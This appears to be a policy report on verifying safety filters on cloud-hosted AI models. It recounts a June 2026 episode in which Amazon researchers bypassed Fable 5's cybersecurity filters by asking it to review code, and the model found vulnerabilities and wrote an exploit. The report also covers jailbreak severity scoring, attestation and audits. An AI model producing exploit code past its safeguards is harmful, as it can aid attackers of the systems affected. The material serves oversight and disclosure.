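Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's reference system blocks 600 of 1,000 such prompts and Bedrock blocks 480. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 percentage points, so with a gap of 12 the filters almost certainly differ. If Bedrock blocked 590, the 1-point gap could easily be chance. The test can therefore miss a small change. It can also miss a change that affects only a type of request that the prompts do not include.

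Fallback can distort comparisons between platforms. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the institute's software for testing models can use Anthropic's server-side fallback, but ignores it with a warning on Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Azure. The same test could therefore record an answer from Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's service and a refusal on Bedrock, even if both ran the same classifier. The software records which model answered, so testers can separate the effect of fallback from that of the classifier.

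Filters that act without telling the user are harder to check. At launch, Fable 5 had such a safeguard against requests that could help develop competing AI models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, which would average fewer than one in a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests. With no refusal marker to count, an outsider would have to notice that some answers were worse than they should be. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, according to Fortune (2026).

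#### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip in the server computes and signs a fingerprint of the software as it loads. Someone who knows the approved software's fingerprint can compare the two. If the fingerprint also covers the weights and classifiers, a match shows that this machine loaded the agreed versions. Cai and colleagues regarded such hardware as a promising way to prove which model a host runs.

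AWS offers signed fingerprints to customers who run their own programs in isolated environments, and has described using them inside Bedrock's newer engine to protect weights and prompts. It is less clear whether Anthropic or a regulator can check those fingerprints independently. AWS also designs the hardware and vouches for the signing keys, so the fingerprints would be of little use to a regulator that distrusted AWS entirely.

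Each new classifier would change the fingerprint, so Anthropic would have had to approve a new fingerprint for the June update and for each later revision. Regulators would need the updated list to tell authorised changes from unauthorised ones. A valid fingerprint does not show whether the filter works well, and it covers only the machines that report one.

#### Audits

An auditor with access to AWS's records could look for problems that outside tests miss. For the June classifier, the auditor could compare the date Anthropic delivered it with the date AWS installed it in each Region, and check whether AWS served any Fable traffic in between. The auditor could also check who can disable a filter and whether the system records each time someone does.

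Audits cover a limited period, and AWS could change the software the day after one ends. Regular tests from ordinary accounts could catch some later changes if AWS cannot tell the testers from other customers. The results of CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards apply to Bedrock only if Bedrock runs the same classifier, with the same settings, as the service CAISI tested.

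## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. AWS removed the models from Bedrock the same evening at Anthropic's request. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls.

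### From launch to the order

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Customers could get Fable 5 that day from Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. On Bedrock, AWS started in Northern Virginia and Stockholm and opened the model to accounts gradually, so some customers probably never had a chance to use it. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told government officials the launch date several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

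In those first days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. Most of what is known about the government's reaction comes from unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

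Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then decided to block access, and President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Washington Examiner summarised.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict on how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to take Fable 5 down. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign of the government's concern.

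That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter took effect immediately. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) later described the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter, but the press accounts place that deadline hours earlier.

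### An order to the developer, and a request to the host

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times reprinted Bloomberg's story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed an individual licence to export either model to any country or release it to a "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reason for the restriction and set no end date. He wrote only to Anthropic and, as CADE pointed out, did not order a general shutdown.

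Anthropic could switch off the services it runs itself, including Claude Platform on AWS, but had to ask AWS to cut off access on Bedrock. AWS posted a notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, which was 9:26 pm on Friday in Washington, about four hours after the letter arrived. AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" to support compliance with the directive, according to a copy of its status page in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). AWS did not mention any order addressed to itself.

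The models may have stopped working on Bedrock somewhat before or after AWS posted the notice. Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

The government needed only one letter to the developer to remove the models from every company that offered them. If Lutnick had written only to AWS, a Bedrock customer could have opened an account with Anthropic or Google Cloud and continued using Fable 5 that weekend. To prevent this, the government would have had to find each host and write to it separately. The government also did not need to know how Bedrock's Regions, endpoints or permissions worked, since Anthropic and AWS dealt with those.

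The weakness of this approach is that the government depended on a company it had not ordered to do anything. AWS had good reasons to cooperate, and did so within hours. Amazon had raised the alarm itself, and continuing to serve the models would have risked trouble with both the government and an important supplier. A host based abroad, or one in a commercial dispute with the developer, might have asked for proof of the order or taken several days.

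### How customers found out

Customers had no time to prepare. On Friday evening, programs that relied on Fable 5 stopped getting answers from it, and the companies running them had to work out why. AWS filed its notice under Northern Virginia, although the text covered every Region, so a company that monitored only Stockholm could have missed it. Among sites that republish outage notices, Pingoru classed it as a major incident, while IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) labelled it "Minor".

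Hosts normally give much more notice when they retire a model. For example, Google Cloud's product update feed, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), announced on 8 July that xAI's Grok 4.1 models would shut down on 20 August. This gave customers six weeks to switch, and the entry listed the alternatives and the error that requests would return after the shutdown.

Every other Claude model stayed available, so customers could switch to Opus 4.8. But a company with an automatic fallback might still have had an interruption if its code retried only after a classifier's refusal. That code would probably not have detected that a model had been withdrawn, so the company would have needed a separate rule for withdrawals.

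Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for Fable and Mythos in less obvious places, such as sales systems and programs that adopt the newest model automatically, and to check aliases, which are general names that a developer can point to a different model at any time. A company might have depended on Fable 5 without ever choosing it by name.

### Why American customers lost access too

Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. In its public summary, Anthropic described an order about foreign nationals, but the letter's licence requirement for exports to any destination would probably also have covered an American engineer using the model from Mexico City.

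Inside the United States, the letter covered fewer people than the phrase "foreign national" suggests. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents. A Canadian in Ohio could therefore have continued to use Fable 5 with a green card but not with a temporary visa. To apply the rule correctly, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status as well as their nationality.

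The licence procedure could not have solved the problem that evening. Anthropic would have had to apply and wait, and customers with staff or users abroad could not have used the model in the meantime.

Only a small group of approved organisations could use Mythos 5. AWS and Anthropic knew which ones they were, and could perhaps have let the American ones keep access. But those organisations also employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic faced penalties if any of these employees used the model.

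The order changed least for China and Russia, where officials had the strongest reason for concern, because Anthropic already barred customers there and foreign companies controlled by owners in either country. The people who newly lost access were therefore mostly citizens of allied countries, foreign residents of the United States and, because of the way Anthropic complied, Americans.

The withdrawal distinguished between models much more precisely than between users. AWS left Opus 4.8 and the rest of the Claude family running, since a host can refuse requests for one model without affecting others. A host can also cut off a single organisation. According to Herrera and Nolan's source close to Anthropic, the government asked the company some weeks before the Fable launch to end a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so.

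### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Amazon has not published its researchers' report, so outsiders depend on accounts from people who have read it. Anthropic and the government agree that the researchers got Fable 5 to do some security work that its filters should have blocked, but disagree about how dangerous that was.

Administration officials said that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for treating the finding as an isolated case when the company could have fixed the problem or paused access.

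Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its statement on the day of the order, it said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

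In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that the model had also written code to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. It had not mentioned this in its statement of 12 June. By then Anthropic had tested whether weaker models could do the same work.

| Task in Amazon's report | Models that Anthropic says could also do it |
|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
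| Write code demonstrating the one exploit | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

This comparison supports Anthropic on an important point. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that anyone could already use, and Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. If these models could write the same exploit, withholding Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny them that ability.

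The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers produced. The government could reasonably worry that someone else could use the same bypass on harder targets, where Fable 5 might do much better than Haiku 4.5. To test this, Anthropic would have had to apply the technique to difficult, previously unknown vulnerabilities and compare the results with those of weaker models. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it did not describe such a test. Anthropic also chose the models and ran the comparison itself.

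One outside expert agreed with Anthropic after reading the report, which the company had given her. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response was disproportionate.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) listed concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

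According to the same report, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Other news reports suggested the company was SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

The government and Anthropic had also been in conflict for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose unless the terms excluded autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude.

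These other motives would explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5 in the order, which the bypass does not. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved customers without the cybersecurity blocks, so a flaw in Fable 5's filters made no difference to what those customers could do. Concern about who was getting access to Mythos would have been a reason to include it. But Lutnick gave no explanation in the letter, and the Commerce Department declined to comment when Bloomberg asked.

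### Amazon's conflicting roles

Amazon runs the models on Bedrock, where it also sells its own Nova models, and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It was in the first group of companies to get Mythos to find flaws in their own software. In June, the warning that led the government to act came from Amazon, and Anthropic then had to ask Amazon to remove the models.

Some of these interests gave Amazon reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public, and a government crackdown could reduce the value of Amazon's stake. AWS also stood to lose revenue from the model. But Amazon also hosts many customers whose systems attackers might target with Fable 5, which gave it a good reason to report a security problem to the government. Amazon makes competing models too, so it could gain from trouble at Anthropic, but none of the reports offers evidence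 that this influenced Jassy.

It is also unclear what Amazon wanted the government to do. Jassy did not limit his warning to Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls. We also do not know whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. The company said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions. Amazon then stepped back from the negotiations. One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about the company having "snitched".

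Other developers on Bedrock are in a similar position, because Amazon can test the models it hosts and pass the results to the government. Any customer can do this, but few have a chief executive who regularly speaks with the White House. A developer could ask a host to agree in advance on how to report serious flaws, including how long the developer would have to respond before the host went to officials. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before telling the government, so such an agreement would have helped only if it had given Anthropic more time or a clearer idea of what it had to fix.

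### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Members of Congress had little more information than the public. When a group of them wrote to ask the Commerce Department about the order on 18 June, they relied on public accounts and conversations with experts for its terms (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

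Claims that the models returned on 18 June conflict with Anthropic's account and with reporting from that day. An Anthropic executive in Seoul said he was confident the models would be back within days, and Politico reported that a deal was in progress. Herrera and Nolan wrote that evening that nobody knew how access would be restored.

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved a set of US organisations for access on 26 June. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) put the number at roughly 100. The government could approve a short list of named organisations but could not do the same for everyone who used Fable 5. It is unclear whether the approved organisations had to keep their foreign employees from using the model.

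On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders. Access to Fable 5 began returning the next day, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anthropic restored its own services that day and promised to re-enable the cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

Access through Bedrock resumed almost as quickly. A tester at Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 at 15:50 Japanese time on 1 July, or 2:50 am in Washington (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The model had been unavailable on Bedrock for just over 18 days.

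Only part of the service worked that morning. The tester reached the model through the US inference profile on bedrock-runtime. The global profile returned an internal error when called from Virginia. When called from Tokyo, it returned a data retention error, perhaps because the tester had opted in only in Virginia. On bedrock-mantle, requests using the model's ID returned a "does not exist" error in all five Regions the tester tried. Classmethod appears to have reached the model on bedrock-mantle in a later test on 5 July.

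AWS listed Fable 5 as active in five Regions on 1 July, up from two on 10 June. The quick return to more Regions than before suggests that AWS had blocked requests without deleting its copies of the weights, although neither AWS nor Anthropic has confirmed this.

The public record for the other hosts is thinner.

| Service | Access ended | Access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | By about 10 pm Eastern, 12 June | 1 July |
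| Amazon Bedrock | Around 9:26 pm Eastern, 12 June, when AWS posted its notice | By 2:50 am Eastern, 1 July, through the US profile |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | Date unclear |
| Google Cloud | Time unclear | Date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Time unclear | Date unclear |

GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement saying it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) listed the launch, but they had no entry for the removal as of 30 June, and their feed had none for the return by mid-August. On 29 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still in dispute, Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available in Foundry (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026).

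Fable 5 returned with the classifier that Anthropic had added in June. Under a new limit, some of Anthropic's subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed credits. Customers still had any answers they had saved during the first four days, and anyone who had already used the model to find a vulnerability still had that finding.

### What Anthropic agreed to

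Press accounts during the talks said officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass (Herrera and Nolan). Many security experts think this is impossible with current methods. But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the one reported technique, which is a much weaker standard.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. If it learned of a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, it would notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing. It would also give officials its reports on attackers before publishing them, create teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.

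Anthropic said these commitments partly continued existing work, and it is unclear how many of them the government demanded. Early access was not new, since US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The promise to report bypasses is probably the addition most relevant to June. Officials might have judged Amazon's finding differently if Anthropic had brought it to them itself, along with its comparison of weaker models.

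None of this limits what the government can do in future. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the June controls had not gone through interagency review and that the law had not required it (S&P Global, 2026). Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter who called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now avoid releasing a powerful model without the administration's agreement.

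### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had already agreed on how to measure the danger of a bypass. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with other companies, and that scale gives a mixed result when applied to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | Likely score for Amazon's finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Added capability | Low, on Anthropic's evidence | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit |
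| Range of attacks | Uncertain | The report covers some vulnerabilities and one exploit, but the technique might work on other code |
| Ease of use in an attack | Possibly high for finding flaws, lower for a full attack | Asking a model to review code takes little skill, but an attacker still has to turn a flaw into an intrusion |
| Ease of discovery | Probably high | Ordinary security questions were enough, and the press soon described the method in outline |

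Anthropic has not explained how it would combine the scores. Amazon's finding would be minor if added capability counted most, but officials could call it moderately serious if ease of use and discovery counted just as much. The scale would therefore help only if the companies and the government also agreed on how to weigh the criteria and who would run the comparison with weaker models.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a bypass that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and a programme on HackerOne, a site where researchers submit security flaws. It did not specify how severe a bypass would have to be for it to withdraw a model, or for a host such as AWS to stop serving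 the model without waiting for Anthropic.

### Circumstances that made the withdrawal easier

Customers had had less than four days to build on Fable 5, and companies that had done so could return to the model they had used the previous week. Opus 4.8 was also good enough for many of the same tasks. A hospital that had spent a year testing its software with one model could not have switched so easily, even to a good substitute, because it would have had to repeat its tests. If the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw all its models, Bedrock customers would have had to move to another developer.

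Only Anthropic and a few hosts had the weights, and the hosts all did what Anthropic asked, so nobody had to recover a copy from a customer's building or persuade an unwilling company. If Anthropic had refused, the government would have had to approach AWS directly or go to court, and either would probably have taken longer than one evening.

Anthropic cut off everyone, so nobody could get around the rule by lying about their nationality, borrowing an American colleague's login or routing requests through Virginia. If it had cut off only foreign users, they would have had a reason to try all three, and AWS would have had to tell them apart from the Americans who still had access.

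## What law and contract can require of a cloud host

AWS took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off Bedrock in June at Anthropic's request. The government had written only to Anthropic. If AWS had refused, the outcome would have depended on a private contract and on export rules written long before companies sold access to AI models.

### The contracts behind a Bedrock model

A call to Claude on Bedrock depends on three agreements: between the customer and AWS, between the customer and Anthropic, and between Anthropic and AWS.

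AWS's terms make customers responsible for what their users do. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy Restrictions for Bedrock* records the May 2026 wording, which bars customers from using Bedrock to produce content that breaks AWS's Acceptable Use Policy and requires them to build safeguards that stop their users from doing so. If someone uses a travel company's chatbot to write phishing emails, AWS can hold the travel company responsible without learning who the person was. The clause gives AWS grounds to suspend a customer but does not require it to.

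Anthropic's terms add its usage policy and its rules on regions and ownership, but on Bedrock Anthropic depends on AWS to suspend customers that break them. The two companies have not published their agreement, so outsiders do not know how quickly AWS must act, whether Anthropic has to give a reason, or who pays if a customer sues. AWS acted within about four hours in June, which could reflect a strict contractual duty or simply a willingness to help.

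Customers had little contractual protection. In July, the law firm Spencer Fane noted that an 18-day suspension falls between the short outages that cloud contracts compensate with service credits and the long failures that let a customer terminate. The firm advised customers to negotiate separate terms for withdrawals caused by a government, including a requirement that the seller warn them of any pending order.

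Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that question.

### Whether the June order bound AWS

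The Commerce Department did not publish its letter to Anthropic, so early commentators had to guess at its legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because foreign military intelligence might obtain the item.

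BIS can send this kind of notice, known as an "is informed" letter, without public consultation. S&P Global reported that other departments do not have to approve it.

The second ground matches the only concern that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule to every foreign person.

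Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "you must submit an application" for a licence, according to the letter's text in News Times. The duty to get a licence therefore fell on Anthropic, and no similar letter to AWS has become public.

AWS would still have taken a legal risk by ignoring the letter. US export rules also penalise anyone who knowingly helps another company break a licence requirement. If AWS had kept answering requests from a customer in Munich, prosecutors could have argued that it was helping Anthropic export without a licence. AWS could have replied that answering a request is not an export. BIS could have removed part of this uncertainty by sending AWS a letter too, which its procedure for such letters would not have prevented.

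On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Approved organisations could therefore use the model without checking their employees' nationality. This replaced a rule about individuals with an allow-list of organisations, which a host can enforce by account number.

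When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for doing this and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. A company that builds on Fable through Bedrock could therefore lose access again because of a dispute over commitments it has never seen.

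### Whether answering a prompt is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control: a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and access to the running model. Controlling each would require something different of a host.

Weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because whoever receives them can run the model. Rozenshtein points out that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use its API, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. On Bedrock, however, AWS keeps working copies in the Regions where it runs a model, and for Fable 5 these included Stockholm at launch. A control on weights could therefore require a licence before anyone sent a copy to Sweden, even if every customer using it was American.

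The legal case for controlling outputs depends on what they contain. The export regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, so working code for a cyberattack might qualify. A host could comply with such a rule by blocking those answers while still serving foreign customers. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that the filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

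Control over access has the least support in earlier practice. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises three opinions BIS gave to cloud companies. In 2009, BIS said a provider is not the exporter when a customer creates data on the provider's computers and then exports it. In 2011, it said the provider does not need licences for foreign IT staff who could see controlled data on its network. In 2014, it said letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of the software if they do not download it.

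The 2014 opinion comes closest to Bedrock, where a customer receives an answer but not the model. Another comparison in Harvard Law Review also favours the cloud companies. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release.

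Commerce could argue that a model is different because rivals can copy some of its abilities through distillation. This argument is strongest against customers who send enormous numbers of questions, and much weaker as a reason to bar an engineer who asks a few a day. Latham & Watkins cautions that the BIS opinions depend on their facts and were not meant to settle every question about cloud computing, so the opinions do not guarantee that AWS would win.

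BIS could avoid some of these arguments by writing a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests the agency could define the technical features that make a model dangerous and add such models to a temporary category on the control list. A published control would apply to anyone exporting a listed model, including a host, whereas the June letter applied to one company's models. But BIS would still have to show that calling a model counts as an export.

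### Rules and bills that affect hosts

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It created a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Spencer Fane noted that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Published accounts of the order describe duties for agencies and options for developers, but no requirement for a host to restrict anyone's access.

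According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. His statement made the arrangement sound less voluntary, and it gives developers a reason to cooperate. Hosts will probably have to enforce whatever list of partners a developer and the government agree on.

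Policymakers have also considered making cloud companies check their customers' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such a scheme for the United States, which Microsoft had already proposed. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made US cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. It covered services on which customers run software of their choice, which clearly includes rented servers but might not include Bedrock when a customer only sends prompts to a ready-made model. Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

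The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Its sponsors were mainly concerned about China renting chips it cannot buy.

BIS acted on that concern on 16 November, when it issued a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia and other listed places. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) reports a threshold of 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, BIS's measure for chips, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), an operator can also need a licence for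 chips it already has if it starts using them for such a customer. The rule could affect AWS's overseas data centres, but it is poorly suited to keeping one person from using one model because it regulates computing capacity.

The Remote Access Security Act would come much closer to covering the situation in June. It would let BIS regulate a foreign person's internet or cloud access to an item covered by US export law if the Commerce Secretary found that its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS would then have to decide which items to cover and who needs a licence. The bill defines remote access as access from a location other than the item's, so it would clearly cover an engineer in Munich calling a model in Virginia, and perhaps a Canadian calling it from Ohio.

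The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed new authority to regulate remote access, though supporters of the June order could see it as Congress confirming a power BIS already had.

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them, and its sponsors will have to start again if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January.

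### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department has applied a different kind of pressure, as a buyer. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court in June, and Rozenshtein considered it much harder to defend legally than the export order.

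A designation of this kind affects what the department and its contractors can buy or use. It does not require a cloud company to remove a model from sale. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft evidently did not treat it as a general ban, since all three offered Fable 5 to ordinary customers in June. In November, AWS also listed Fable 5.1 in one of its GovCloud Regions for government work.

Companies with both military and civilian customers are harder cases. An engineering firm might be allowed to use Claude to design hospital ventilation but not to work on a Navy contract, and AWS cannot tell from a prompt which contract the work belongs to. The firm could set up a separate AWS account for military work and block Claude there, but it would be responsible for keeping the military work in that account.

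### The European Commission's power over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a more explicit power to remove a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with those rules, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine, whereas Lutnick's letter took effect immediately.

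Under the Act, a model's provider is generally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude, even when AWS runs the model. The Commission would write to Anthropic, which would have to get AWS to act, as it did in June. Amazon is both provider and host of its own Nova models, so the Commission could deal with it directly.

To carry out such an order, AWS would have to decide which customers are part of the EU market. The Region in a request does not show where the customer is, so AWS would probably start with the country where the account is registered. That would miss some European users of foreign companies' products.

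The Commission could also ask Anthropic to reduce a risk without withdrawing the model, for example by strengthening a classifier. AWS would then have to install the new version wherever it answers European customers' requests, which could include servers in Tokyo if it uses global routing.

### The case for using cloud companies as intermediaries

All these rules depend on a host carrying out someone else's decision. Some researchers think governments should make this role a formal legal duty. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for AI, should secure their infrastructure and help enforce AI rules. The paper gives them four roles, and Bedrock already performs part of each.

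| Role | What the provider would do | Closest practice on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect AI systems and infrastructure from theft and attack | AWS keeps model weights in accounts that customers and developers cannot enter |
| Record-keeper | Keep information that helps regulators see what is happening | AWS logs calls and stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and what they are doing | AWS applies Anthropic's verification to Mythos, and classifiers check requests |
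| Enforcer | Act against customers who break the rules | AWS refuses requests, suspends accounts and withdraws models |

AWS currently does these things under its own policies and private agreements, whereas the proposal would make them legal duties and let a regulator punish providers that neglected them.

The argument rests on the premise that advanced AI needs so much computing power that most developers and users depend on a few large suppliers. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, compare renting chips with selling them. A company that exports a chip controls where it goes first, but not where the buyer sends it afterwards. A cloud company can restrict access by country at any time. A cloud host can restrict access to a model like Claude in the same way, because the weights stay with the developer and its hosts. The premise is much weaker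 for open-weight models, which customers can run themselves.

The next premise is that the provider can recognise activity that matters. This depends heavily on whether the customer is training a model or using one.

#### Training and inference

Most of the early proposals were about training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would occupy roughly 10,000 H100 chips for a month. A cloud company would have weeks to question one customer about one job before it started.

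A single answer from a model takes far less computing than training does. If the model performs 10¹² operations to produce each fragment of a word, an answer of 1,000 fragments takes 10¹⁵, and it would take 10 billion such answers to match a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A host that measures only computing power therefore can't distinguish a dangerous answer from a cooking recipe. The host also has only moments to decide whether to allow an answer, often for an account that serves thousands of people.

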